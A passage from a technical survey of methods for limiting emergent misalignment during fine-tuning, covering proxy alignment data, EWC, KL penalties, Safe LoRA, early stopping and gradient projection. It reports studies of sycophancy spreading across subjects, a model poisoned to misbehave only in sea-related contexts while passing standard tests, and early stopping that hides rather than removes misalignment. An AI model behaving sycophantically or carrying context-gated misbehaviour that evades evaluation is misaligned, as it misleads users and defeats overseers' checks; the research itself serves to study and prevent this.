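Theorem 2 implies that corrections about divisors should not reduce task performance. The user is always right in the task data and always wrong in the corrections, so the two share no prompts. A developer who wants a model to give bad medical advice has no comparable examples to use, because the closest alignment examples would be good answers to medical questions, which conflict with the task.

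The divisor result is discouraging for a developer who doesn't know what will go wrong. A developer who suspects sycophancy about divisors can add a few training examples in which the model corrects false claims about them. It is harder to protect subjects the developer hasn't thought of, and corrections about capital cities didn't carry over even to divisors, the subject of the task.

### The toy experiment

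Azarbal and colleagues varied the alignment data more systematically in the experiment with colours and trigger words. Each of the seven categories had 15 trigger words or strings. The model first learned the colours for 12 triggers from each category, with 20 points on the square per trigger. Training on positive-emotion words with swapped colours then cut the model's accuracy in the other six categories to zero.

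Azarbal and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting. But with only three colours, a model that had forgotten the rule and was guessing would be right about a third of the time. A score of zero suggests that the model applied the new colours to every category. If so, it had learned a broad rule from data that fitted a narrow one equally well, as in one explanation of emergent misalignment.

Adding one trigger from another category mostly restored the colours for that trigger alone. When Azarbal and colleagues added five triggers from a single category, 100 examples in all, the model also improved on other triggers in that category and on categories absent from the training data. They call this wider improvement "spillover". It appeared with objects, foods, actions and animals, but only after they had added several triggers.

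Negative emotions and random strings were surprising exceptions. Negative emotions were the hardest to restore, and training on them rarely helped any other category, even though they are the closest category to positive emotions, the one that was changed. One might expect a word like "sad" to show the model most clearly where the new rule stops. Random strings, which have the least in common with positive emotions, recovered much of their accuracy after a single trigger. Distance in meaning may not be the reason. Random strings also look different from words and had a different colour rule from the other categories from the start, so they may have been easier for the model to tell apart.

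How well alignment examples work therefore seems to depend on their distance from both the test prompts and the task data. In both experiments, they worked best on prompts similar to themselves. The successful corrections in the divisor example were very close to the task data, but in the toy experiment the examples closest to it worked worst.

*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) also suggests that safety data can be harmful when it is close to the task. Llama-2 models whose safety training resembled the later task data ended up less safe than models whose safety training did not, by up to 10.33% in harmfulness score. But the safety training in those experiments came first, and the later fine-tuning could overwrite it, whereas Azarbal and colleagues trained on both kinds of data together. Alignment examples close to the task may therefore help while the model is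 training on them, but their effect may be vulnerable to later fine-tuning that leaves them out.

### Where the theorems and the experiments disagree

The distance between prompts in Theorem 1 can be calculated for the toy experiment. The six categories that should stay the same have 90 triggers in total. Excluding the points on the square, the sum over prompts is 1.98 when the proxy data contains one of these triggers and 1.89 when it contains five. In both cases the bound is more than three times $C$, so it guarantees nothing, yet five triggers from a suitable category clearly helped. The sum is the same whether a single trigger is a food or a random string, although the random string did much more to restore its own category.

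This is consistent with Theorem 1, which gives only an upper bound on the damage. But the theorem doesn't explain spillover, because its bound accounts for protection only on the prompts in the proxy data.

Theorem 2 is more accurate in the toy experiment. The added triggers included no positive emotions, so the bound on harm to the task is zero, and the model did keep the new colours. In the medical example, the general alignment examples probably shared no exact prompts with the medical questions, so the bound should again be near zero. However, when Azarbal and colleagues weighted those examples enough to restore alignment, the model gave bad medical advice less often.

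The likely reason is that the theorem treats every prompt separately, while a network generalises between them. Training on good answers to general questions also pushes the model towards good answers on medicine. The same generalisation lets a few alignment examples protect other prompts, so the developer can't easily have one effect without the other. A network flexible enough to satisfy the theorem's assumptions could learn the task without any trade-off, but nothing would make its good behaviour extend beyond the examples.

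### Refusals spread more easily

*Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that a single safety example restored models' refusals after fine-tuning on harmful data. The models then gave harmful answers to harmful requests about as often as they had before the fine-tuning, regardless of how many harmful examples they had trained on, and their performance on useful tasks did not suffer.

*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that the gradients of safety examples lie in a small number of directions, while those of ordinary tasks spread over many. It also reports that the gradient from one safety example covers nearly the same directions as the gradient from a whole batch. If so, a training step that makes the model refuse one harmful request should make it refuse many others too.

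*DataRx* (2026) describes the protection from randomly chosen safety data as highly inconsistent, and reports that in three models, harder examples gave better protection than easier ones. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), the most reliable choice was a set of refusals that covered many categories of harm. Kaczér and colleagues, by contrast, removed refusals from the examples they had selected to protect against emergent misalignment, because refusals led to more incoherent answers to general questions. These choices are compatible, because training on refusals helps a model decline harmful requests, whereas emergent misalignment often appears in answers to innocent questions, where there is nothing to refuse.

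Success with refusals is therefore weak evidence about other kinds of alignment. The divisor results suggest that sycophancy doesn't have a small set of shared directions, since corrections on one subject failed to protect another.

### Contexts that nobody listed

To apply Theorem 1, a developer must specify the distribution of prompts to protect, and Azarbal and colleagues chose their test categories in advance. So neither the theorem nor the experiments give much assurance about a context that nobody thought to include.

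Dubiński and colleagues deliberately trained a model to misbehave in a context that the usual test questions don't cover. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest ordinary dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual general questions, and it did as well as the original on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. But when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for boredom on a road trip. For a question about making quick money in the maritime industry, the rate was 4.3%.

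The ordinary recipes had taught the model to confine its bad behaviour to topics connected with the sea, rather than to fish recipes alone. A developer listing contexts to protect would probably include health, crime and politics long before fishing trips.

More alignment data reduces the problem but does not fully remove it. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful, harmless and honest answers. When they asked for answers as Python strings, 0.41% were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without that instruction. Most of the misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions.

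Instead of listing contexts to test, a developer can test the model on a random sample of real users' prompts. If $n$ such prompts produce no misaligned answers, the developer can be 95% confident that the overall rate of misaligned answers is below about $3/n$. The sample covers unlisted contexts, but only in proportion to how often they occur. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 concerns the sea, and that 8.7% of the answers to those prompts are misaligned. A test on 3,000 random prompts would then find no misaligned answers about the sea roughly 77% of the time. If it found none on other topics either, the developer could correctly report an overall rate below 0.1%, despite the 8.7% rate on prompts about the sea.

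## Can side effects be limited without any alignment data?

A developer who has no examples of good behaviour can still penalise differences between the fine-tuned model and the reference model. If the reference model behaves well, a model that stays close to it probably will too. Developers can measure the difference in weights, answer probabilities or hidden activations. Comparing probabilities or activations requires prompts, which can come from the task data. A developer can also fine-tune without a penalty and either stop before the model has moved far or undo part of the change afterwards.

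### A limit on how far the weights move

Zhu and colleagues bounded the weights in order to protect old facts. Chen and colleagues analyse the same constraint for alignment:

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{task}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\theta - \theta_0\| \le \varepsilon.$$

Their guarantee depends on a local Lipschitz assumption, which limits how steeply the alignment loss can change near the reference model. Let $\ell_s(\theta)$ be the average loss on the original alignment data. For every $\theta$ within the limit, they assume that

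$$|\ell_s(\theta) - \ell_s(\theta_0)| \le L_s\,\|\theta - \theta_0\|.$$

Theorem 3 then bounds the damage to alignment, $G_s$:

$$G_s(\theta) \le G_s(\theta_0) + L_s\,\varepsilon.$$

If $L_s$ is 2 and the weights may move by 0.1, the loss rises by at most 0.2. The proof takes one line because the assumption already limits the rise in loss. Unlike the bound for proxy data, this one has no terms for mismatched prompts or answers. The argument works for any set of prompts, even those nobody thought of, but each set has its own constant $L_s$. Estimating the constant requires the data that the method is meant to avoid using. The constant must also hold for the most damaging direction in which the weights could move, so it may be very large.

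Theorem 4 concerns $G_f$, the excess loss on the task data. Let $g$ be the gradient of the task loss at the reference model, and let $L'_f$ limit how sharply the task loss curves nearby. The theorem is

$$G_f(\theta) \le G_f(\theta_0) - \frac{\|g\|^2}{2L'_f}.$$

The proof compares the constrained solution with a single step from the reference model. A gradient descent step of size $\alpha$ lowers the task loss by at least $(\alpha - L'_f\alpha^2/2)\|g\|^2$, which is largest at $\alpha = 1/L'_f$. The constrained solution must do at least as well as this step, provided the step stays within the limit. That requires $\varepsilon \ge \|g\|/L'_f$, a condition missing from the theorem. Without this condition, the theorem would imply an improvement even for $\varepsilon = 0$, when the model can't change.

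For a smaller $\varepsilon$, the same argument guarantees an improvement of only $\varepsilon\|g\| - L'_f\varepsilon^2/2$. With $\|g\| = 2$ and $L'_f = 10$, the full step has length 0.2 and lowers the task loss by at least 0.2. If the weights may move by only 0.05, the guaranteed improvement falls to about 0.09.

Theorem 4 sets a minimum on how much the model learns but no maximum, so only an experiment supports the claim that this constraint reduces capability more. Chen and colleagues used the same Llama-2-7B set-up as before and replaced the limit with a penalty on the squared distance between the weights. A heavier penalty reduced the damage to alignment, as Theorem 3 predicts, but the model learned less of the task than it did with a penalty on proxy alignment data. The comparison somewhat favours the proxy data, because the experiment measured alignment by the loss on general instructions,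 and training on similar instructions lowers that loss directly.

Soligo and colleagues argue that in emergent misalignment, the broad solution is closer to the reference model than the narrow one. If so, a plain distance limit can reduce side effects only by reducing learning. Suppose the broad solution is at a distance of 1.0 and the narrow one at 1.5. A limit of 1.2 would rule out the narrow solution, which the developer wants, but allow the broad one. A limit of 0.5 would rule out both, and the model would probably learn a weak version of the broad behaviour.

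### Elastic weight consolidation

Some weights matter more than others for the behaviour the developer wants to keep. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, therefore gave each weight its own penalty. Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), trains on a new task after an old one by minimising

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,\bigl(\theta_i - \theta_{0,i}\bigr)^2,$$

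where $\theta_{0,i}$ is the value that weight $i$ had at the end of the old task. The number $F_i$ comes from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. Near a minimum of the old loss, it approximates the curvature, or how quickly that loss rises as weight $i$ moves away from its old value. One can estimate it from squared gradients, which makes it affordable for large models.

A model with two weights shows the benefit of the EWC penalty. Suppose changing the weights by $a$ and $b$ raises the old loss by $\frac{1}{2}(100a^2 + b^2)$, and the new task only requires that $a + b = 1$. An equal penalty on both weights gives $a = b = 0.5$, which raises the old loss by 12.6. The EWC penalty gives $a = 0.01$ and $b = 0.99$, which raises it by only 0.5. The second solution is further from the starting point, so ranking by distance alone would wrongly favour the first.

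Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same pattern in a network that classified handwritten digits. Each new task shuffled the pixels of the images differently. Ordinary training on a new task destroyed performance on the old one. An equal penalty on all weights preserved more of the old task but prevented the network from learning the new one properly. EWC preserved the old task and still let the network learn the new one. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the work in a paper with the same title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, and confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting and slows learning slightly.

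EWC still needs old data, but only once. Kirkpatrick and colleagues computed the $F_i$ when they switched tasks, then trained on the new data alone. For alignment, the developer would need prompts that bring out the behaviour to be preserved, and would again have to choose which ones to use. If the $F_i$ were computed on refusals, for instance, the weights that matter for sycophancy might still be free to change. The method also leaves out interactions between weights, and its estimate of the damage is reliable only near the original model.

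### Comparing the models on the task prompts

Kaczér and colleagues tested a KL penalty computed on the task data itself. With $T$ for the task data and the reference model first in the divergence, such a penalty gives

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim T}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)\bigr].$$

The two terms pull in opposite directions on the same prompts. If $\mu_f(y \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ in the task data, and the network can represent any probabilities, the best compromise is

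$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\mu_f(y \mid x) + \lambda\,p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)}{1 + \lambda}.$$

Suppose the task data always gives a certain harmful answer to a medical question, and the reference model gives it with probability 0.001. The penalty directly limits this narrow behaviour, so the trained model gives that answer with probability 0.91 for $\lambda = 0.1$, 0.50 for $\lambda = 1$ and 0.09 for $\lambda = 10$.

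A KL penalty on non-medical prompts does not inherently conflict with the task loss, because the narrow solution can reach the lowest possible task loss with zero penalty, whatever the penalty's weight. In a real network, some conflict remains because training on one set of prompts affects the answers to others.

That influence between prompts is also the only reason to expect a penalty on task prompts to limit side effects. Zhang and colleagues measured how fine-tuning changed a model's activations on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. Using the 128 main directions of change on the training prompts, they could reconstruct the changes on individual test prompts with an average cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9, where 1 means exactly the same direction. Preventing the model from changing much on the task prompts should therefore prevent it from changing much on other prompts.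 But if the narrow behaviour and its side effects share directions, the penalty can't easily suppress the side effects without also suppressing the behaviour.

Kaczér and colleagues found that the penalty reduced the narrow behaviour as well as broad misalignment. It also stopped a model from learning arithmetic in which symbols such as "+" and "−" had swapped meanings, but not from learning to answer questions in Faroese. One possible reason is that the original model assigns almost all its probability to answers that use the usual meaning of "+", and a penalty of this kind is strongest where the new answers are very unlikely under the original model.

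The divisor example has the opposite problem. Always agreeing and checking before agreeing produce the same answers on every task prompt, so their KL divergence on those prompts is the same and the penalty doesn't favour checking. The penalty may still slow the spread of sycophancy, while also slowing progress in arithmetic.

Kaczér and colleagues also tried an activation-distance penalty, LDIFS (ℓ2 distance in feature space), which Mukhoti and colleagues had proposed for preserving concepts during fine-tuning:

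$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim T}\bigl[\|h^\theta(x) - h^{\theta_0}(x)\|^2\bigr].$$

Here $h^\theta(x)$ joins the activations at every fifth layer and every token position into one list. The penalty is nearly the same as the one Azarbal and colleagues computed on alignment prompts, but when computed on the task data it had almost no effect on broad misalignment. It hardly changed the narrow behaviour either, which suggests that the chosen strength constrained training very little. A much heavier penalty might reduce misalignment, but it would probably reduce learning too.

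### Safe LoRA

*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) leaves the training unchanged and corrects the weights afterwards. It needs two published versions of the model, one with only pre-training and one with alignment training. For each layer $i$, the difference between their weights is the "alignment matrix".

$$V_i = W_i^{\text{aligned}} - W_i^{\text{base}}.$$

The procedure has four steps:

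1. Fine-tune the aligned model with LoRA, which gives an update $\Delta W_i$ for each layer.
2. Compute a matrix $C_i$ from $V_i$, and use it to transform the update into $C_i\Delta W_i$.
3. Measure the cosine similarity between the original and the transformed update.
4. If the similarity is below a threshold $\tau$, use the transformed update in that layer. Otherwise keep the original.

The intended transformation is a projection, which keeps the part of the update that lies in the space spanned by the alignment matrix and removes the rest:

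$$\hat C_i = V_i\,(V_i^\top V_i)^{-1}\,V_i^\top.$$

When $V_i$ is square, as it is for the layers the researchers trained in Llama-2-7B, the inverse in this formula exists only if $V_i$ is invertible. The formula then reduces to the identity matrix, which would leave the update unchanged. Hsu and colleagues report that this version restored safety, so they can't have computed the identity. Rounding error in the inversion could explain the discrepancy.

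Most of the experiments used a faster approximation, $C_i = V_iV_i^\top/\|V_i\|_F$, where $\|V_i\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $V_i$. It took about 0.009 seconds to compute, compared with 2.2 seconds for the exact version, and mostly gave better results. But it also rescales the update, so it is not a projection. If $V_i$ stretches two directions by 0.5 and 0.1, $C_i$ multiplies the update by 0.49 in the first and 0.02 in the second. When the alignment matrix is small, the method therefore shrinks the update in every direction, which moves the layer back towards the reference model.

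Some results look like this kind of undoing. Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and transformed every layer they had trained. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5, and MT-Bench rated general answer quality from 1 to 10.

| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmfulness | General quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.058 | 6.31 |
| Fine-tuned on harmful examples | 4.66 | 4.54 |
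| Fine-tuned, then Safe LoRA | 1.055 | 6.34 |

Both scores returned almost exactly to their original values, as they would if the method had removed nearly everything the model had learned. This is a good result for a provider who wants to block a malicious customer, but it would be a failure for a developer who wants a model to give bad medical advice and nothing worse.

A second experiment gives better evidence that the method can be selective. The researchers mixed the 100 harmful examples with 1,000 examples of summarising dialogues. Fine-tuning raised the summarisation score from 34% to 50.7% and harmfulness to 2.63. They then transformed only the seven layers with the lowest similarity, about 11% of those they had trained. This reduced harmfulness to 1.30 and the summarisation score only slightly, to 49.8%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed changes to about 35% of its layers. The training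 used no safety examples, but choosing a good threshold still requires measuring harmfulness.

Safe LoRA also assumes that the difference between the two models contains the property the developer wants to keep. That difference includes everything the alignment training taught, such as following instructions and holding a conversation. If the training also taught the model to agree with users too readily, projecting onto the difference could preserve that sycophancy along with safety.

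Li and colleagues give another reason to doubt that one fixed set of directions works for all kinds of training data. They extracted a misalignment direction from the activations of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model trained on insecure code. Removing that direction from the same model trained instead on bad medical advice made it more misaligned, while removing the medical model's own direction made it less misaligned. The experiment concerns activations, not weights, so it is only indirect evidence against Safe LoRA.

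### Early stopping as a limit on distance

Stopping after a few training steps also keeps the model near the reference. This can be compared with a penalty on distance in the simple case where the task loss is quadratic, with curvature $h$ along one direction. Along that direction, $n$ steps of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ move the model a fraction $1 - (1 - \eta h)^n$ of the way from the reference to the minimum. With a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$, the model that minimises the penalised loss is a fraction $h/(h + \lambda)$ of the way there.

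In a direction where the task loss has curvature 1, stopping after ten steps of size 0.1 moves the model 65% of the way to the task loss's minimum, and training with a penalty of weight 1 moves it 50%. Where the curvature is 0.1, the figures are 10% and 9%. Both methods therefore move the model mainly in directions where the task loss curves sharply. If movement in those directions teaches the task and movement in flatter ones spreads the behaviour, stopping early gives the developer most of the benefit with few side effects.

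Schreiber and Goldstein looked for such a stopping point in experiments with insecure code. They trained each open model for about 40 steps, once on insecure code and once on secure code, and saved it at regular intervals. At each checkpoint, they tested how much of the coding behaviour the model had learned. They also had the model complete 240 sentences, such as "To gain more influence over humans, I would", three times each. Another model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. A checkpoint counted as safe if the insecure-code version did not score significantly worse than the secure-code version.

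In the seven training runs that ended in misalignment, the models had learned 93% of the task on average by their last safe checkpoint, and at least 90% in five of the seven. One DeepSeek-V3.1 run had learned the whole task by step 8 while still safe. OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't release intermediate checkpoints of GPT-4o, so the researchers instead cut the learning rate to 3% of the default. That kept 97.7% of the task performance and removed 76.5% of the misalignment.

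The definition of a safe checkpoint is lenient. A small worsening might not produce a significant difference in 720 completions, so a checkpoint could pass despite it. Searching backwards for the latest checkpoint that passes also favours ones that pass by luck. And the comparison with secure code leaves out any harm that both kinds of training cause.

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested whether hostile system prompts could bring the misalignment back. When prompted to be evil, the early-stopped DeepSeek model gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, closer to the 36% for the version trained on secure code than to the 74% for the fully trained one. Under several such prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, nearly as often as the fully trained version (52% to 53%) and about twice as often as the secure-code version. Stopping early seems to have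 hidden much of the misalignment in Qwen3-235B without preventing it.

Misalignment was much harder to avoid when training on reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned. Eleven had a safe checkpoint, but by then the training loss had made an average of only 38.6% of its total improvement, and none had reached 90%. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this to the similarity between the medical data and their test questions, some of which concern human safety. Truthfulness was easier to preserve. Seven of the models became less truthful, and four of those had a safe checkpoint after at least 90% of the improvement in training loss.

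### Do the two 2026 studies conflict?

Zhang and colleagues trained on risky financial advice and failed to find a narrow solution, which seems to be evidence against limiting side effects without alignment data. They tried 29 learning-rate schedules. Some lowered the rate smoothly, with or without restarts, and others raised and lowered it in cycles. The team then compared every pair of runs with different training losses, checked whether the run with the lower loss was also better aligned, and recorded the largest alignment lead that a lower-loss run had.

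The largest lead was 14 to 16 points out of 100 on 24 questions from a harmfulness benchmark, but only about 2 points on all 320 questions, so the apparent successes were mostly noise. Runs with lower training loss tended to have worse alignment, and the correlation between loss and alignment score was 0.84 on the full benchmark.

The two results are compatible because the studies define success differently. Zhang and colleagues looked for better alignment at the same or a lower training loss, which rules out early stopping because an early-stopped model has a higher loss than a fully trained one. Schreiber and Goldstein accept a higher loss as long as the model has learned the skill. A model may already write insecure code nearly every time while its loss keeps falling, because it is still assigning higher probability to the exact wording of the training examples. Stopping at that point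 sacrifices little skill, even if every training schedule that reaches the lower loss produces an equally misaligned model.

The data also differ. The favourable result comes from insecure code, and mostly from very large models. On medical advice, Schreiber and Goldstein found that alignment worsened early in training, much closer to the steady decline Zhang and colleagues found on financial advice. Both studies therefore suggest that, on advice data, early stopping preserves alignment but leaves part of the task unlearned.

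It is still unclear how large a part this plays, because both studies measured learning on advice data by the training loss. A better test would be to save checkpoints during training on financial or medical advice and count how often each one gives bad advice on new questions in that field. If this rate levelled off well before misalignment appeared elsewhere, early stopping would work for advice too.

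## Can each training step be corrected so that alignment does not worsen?

A developer can also leave the task loss unchanged and correct each training step. Before taking a step, the training algorithm checks whether the step would raise the alignment loss and, if so, removes the part that would raise it. The check uses gradients, so it is accurate only for small steps, and it covers only the alignment examples used to compute the gradients.

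### From a limit on the loss to an angle between gradients

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, wanted a network to learn a series of tasks without forgetting the earlier ones. Their algorithm keeps some examples of each earlier task $k$ in a memory $M_k$. While the network learns task $t$, the problem is

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{task}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(\theta; M_k) \le L(\theta_{t-1}; M_k) \;\text{ for all } k < t,$$

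where $\theta_{t-1}$ stands for the weights at the end of the previous task. With alignment examples as the memory, this is the alignment problem with a tolerance of zero. The loss on earlier tasks may fall but not rise. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato preferred this to holding the old predictions fixed, which would also have prevented improvement.

Enforcing the constraint takes less computation if each step is checked instead of the total change. If no step raises the alignment loss, the loss can't rise over the whole of training, and there is no need to store the old model. The loss is nearly linear over a small step, so its gradient predicts the change. Let $g$ be the task gradient, $a$ the alignment gradient, $d$ the update direction and $\eta$ the step size. A step of $-\eta d$ changes the alignment loss by about $-\eta\langle d, a\rangle$, where the inner product multiplies matching entries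 and adds the results. Under this approximation, the alignment loss doesn't rise if $\langle d, a\rangle \ge 0$, which means that the angle between $d$ and $a$ is at most 90 degrees.

If the task gradient fails this test, the algorithm uses the closest direction that passes:

$$\min_d\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|d - g\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle d, a\rangle \ge 0.$$

With a multiplier $v$, the Lagrangian is $\frac{1}{2}\|d-g\|^2 - v\langle d,a\rangle$, which is lowest at $d = g + va$. When the gradients conflict, the constraint binds, so $\langle g,a\rangle + v\|a\|^2 = 0$. Solving for $v$ gives

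$$d = g - \frac{\langle g, a\rangle}{\|a\|^2}\,a.$$

Suppose the task gradient is $(2, 1)$ and the alignment gradient is $(-1, 1)$. Their inner product is $-1$, so an ordinary step of size 0.1 lowers the task loss by about 0.5 but raises the alignment loss by about 0.1. The correction adds the alignment gradient times a multiplier of 0.5, which gives the direction $(1.5, 1.5)$. A corrected step of the same size leaves the alignment loss unchanged to first order and still lowers the task loss by about 0.45.

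The corrected direction $g + va$ is the gradient of $L_{\text{task}} + vL_{\text{align}}$, so the projection is equivalent to adding an alignment penalty with weight $v$. At every step, the algorithm recalculates $v$ as the smallest weight that prevents a first-order rise in $L_{\text{align}}$. When the gradients don't conflict, $v$ is zero.

When there are several constraints, each has its own multiplier, and the algorithm solves for the multipliers instead of the step. For 20 tasks, that means at most 19 unknowns, whereas one of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's networks had 1.1 million weights. A developer could constrain sycophancy, refusals and honesty separately, so that an improvement in one couldn't hide damage to another.

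Checking each step differs from limiting the total increase in alignment loss. If the loss has already fallen by 0.3, the original constraint would allow a step that raises it by 0.1, but the angle test forbids it. Barrier-based corrections are more flexible because they let the loss rise until it nears the tolerance. The angle test can also be too lenient, because small increases that the linear approximation misses can add up, and the algorithm never compares the current loss with its starting value.

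### Results on images

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested the method on small image classifiers. In one experiment, each of 20 tasks used handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. The table gives the average accuracy on all the tasks at the end of training and the backward transfer, which is the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks since the network learned them.

| Method | Accuracy, one pass through the data | Backward transfer | Accuracy, five passes | Backward transfer |
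|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 53% | −8 points | 43% | −40 points |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 55% | −19 points | 61% | −11 points |
| Gradient episodic memory | 86% | +5 points | 89% | −2 points |
| All tasks shuffled together | 83% | – | 89% | – |

Gradient episodic memory did about as well as training on all the tasks at once. It took 135 seconds, compared with 11 for ordinary training and 169 for elastic weight consolidation. It was slower than ordinary training mainly because it needs a gradient for every earlier task at each step. On CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs, increasing the total memory from 200 to 5,120 examples raised its accuracy from 48.7% to 65.4%.

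The method assumes that the memory is representative, which was reasonable here because the stored examples came from the tasks the network was then tested on. Alignment examples are rarely this representative. In the divisor example, the angle test would detect a step towards sycophancy about divisors only if that step also raised the loss on the corrections about capital cities. Since training on those corrections didn't prevent the sycophancy, the two gradients probably have little in common. Azarbal and colleagues compare gradient projection with other methods.

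### When to project, and onto what

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato project only when the gradients conflict. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) applies the same rule to language models, then adds the alignment gradient multiplied by a fixed number $\rho$. In the example above, $\rho = 0.5$ gives the direction $(1, 2)$, which lowers the alignment loss by about 0.1 and the task loss by about 0.4. With $\rho$ above 4.5, the step would raise the task loss. This method is therefore a fixed penalty whose weight increases automatically whenever the gradients conflict, and the developer still has to choose $\rho$.

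Another rule is to project at every step, which prevents the task gradient from improving alignment even when it otherwise would. If the alignment gradient were $(1, 1)$, an ordinary step along $(2, 1)$ would lower the task loss by about 0.5 and the alignment loss by about 0.3. Projecting gives $(0.5, -0.5)$, which lowers the task loss by only 0.05 and doesn't improve alignment. The example exaggerates the effect, since gradients in large models are usually much closer to perpendicular.

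In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) project every training step, but for the reverse purpose of making a model safer without reducing its abilities. They compute gradients on small datasets for abilities such as reasoning and coding, and remove every component along those gradients from each safety step. They recompute the gradients at regular intervals because the relevant directions can change during training. In two-stage safety training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the projection raised the average gain across safety and capability benchmarks from 34.0% to 42.7%.

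A developer can also compute the protected directions once and keep them fixed. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, do this, again to add safety without losing ability. A layer multiplies its input activations by a weight matrix $W$. They run general tasks through the original model and collect the inputs to each layer as the columns of a matrix $K$. If a weight change $\Delta$ satisfies $\Delta K = 0$, then

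$$(W + \Delta)K = WK,$$

so the layer's output on those inputs stays the same. The null space consists of the directions in which $W$ can change without affecting these outputs. Suppose a layer has one output, the protected input is $(1, 1)$, and training would change the weights by $(3, 1)$. The projection reduces the change to $(1, -1)$. The output for $(1, 1)$ then doesn't change, but the output for another input, $(1, 0)$, changes by 1.

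This guarantee holds for steps of any size, whereas the angle test is only a first-order approximation. But the guarantee covers only the collected inputs, and the more varied they are, the less the model can learn. In a layer 4,096 numbers wide, 4,096 linearly independent inputs would rule out every change. Each token supplies an input, and a few hundred alignment examples can easily contain more than 4,096 tokens. Niu and colleagues therefore protect only the directions in which the inputs vary by more than a small threshold, so the preservation is approximate.

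*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) presents GuardSpace, which keeps a model safe while it learns a task by using a fixed null space to leave activations on harmful prompts unchanged. Harmfulness stayed low even when 20% of the training data was unsafe, and most of the protection came from the null-space projection. Because the null space is built from activations on harmful prompts, it may not protect answers to innocent questions.

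### Safety-Preserving Fine-tuning

*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* proposes a conflict-only rule called Safety-Preserving Fine-tuning, which needs a single alignment example. The example is a request to bypass safety checks, followed by a short refusal. Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the task gradient on a batch of 64 task examples.
2. Compute the alignment gradient on the refusal.
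3. If the inner product of the two gradients is zero or positive, take the ordinary step.
4. Otherwise, find the $k$ main directions of the alignment gradient in each weight matrix, remove those directions from the task gradient, and take the resulting step.

The last operation removes more than Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's projection does, which removes a single direction from the whole gradient. The researchers justify using few directions by their finding that, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ten directions accounted for 85% of the squared size of the safety gradient, compared with 45% for mathematics and 35% for code. The remaining 15% can still conflict with the task, so the corrected step isn't exactly perpendicular to the alignment gradient.

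The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after five passes through each dataset. Before training, the model gave harmful answers to 1.5% of harmful requests.

| Training data | Harmful answers, ordinary training | Harmful answers, with projection | Task score, ordinary training | Task score, with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 95.5% | 1.9% | – | – |
| School mathematics | 7.6% | 0.0% | 84.9% | 84.7% |
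| Database queries | 28.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 98.0% |

For useful tasks, these results are very good, and the added training time is modest. On a mixture of mathematics and harmful examples, projection increased training time from 1.26 to 1.61 GPU-hours. Increasing $k$ from 10 to 100 or more noticeably reduced mathematical accuracy and slowed training. The choice of refusal mattered somewhat, because a refusal about one category of harm didn't always protect against others. The gradient of a single general refusal worked about as well as the average gradient of 64 varied refusals.

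The result on harmful data shows that the method can stop a model from learning to comply with harmful requests. Complying was itself the behaviour in the training data, so the result doesn't show that a model can keep a harmful narrow behaviour without the side effects. The safety tests are weak evidence about sycophancy because they all used harmful requests.

The optimiser can also undo the correction. The convergence proofs cover plain gradient descent, but the experiments used AdamW, which averages recent gradients and rescales each weight's step. If AdamW halves the second entry of the corrected direction $(1.5, 1.5)$ from the earlier example, the direction becomes $(1.5, 0.75)$. Its inner product with the alignment gradient $(-1, 1)$ is $-0.75$, so the alignment loss rises again. A developer could avoid this by projecting the optimiser's final step instead of the gradient.

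### Are there separate directions for safety?

Projection preserves most of the task performance only if the directions that matter for alignment differ from those that matter for the task. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) found no evidence of such a difference. In its experiments, no linear subspace of the weights or activations captured only safe behaviour, and harmful and helpful prompts produced activations in overlapping regions. The paper concludes that projection is unlikely to reduce harmfulness without a comparable loss of usefulness.

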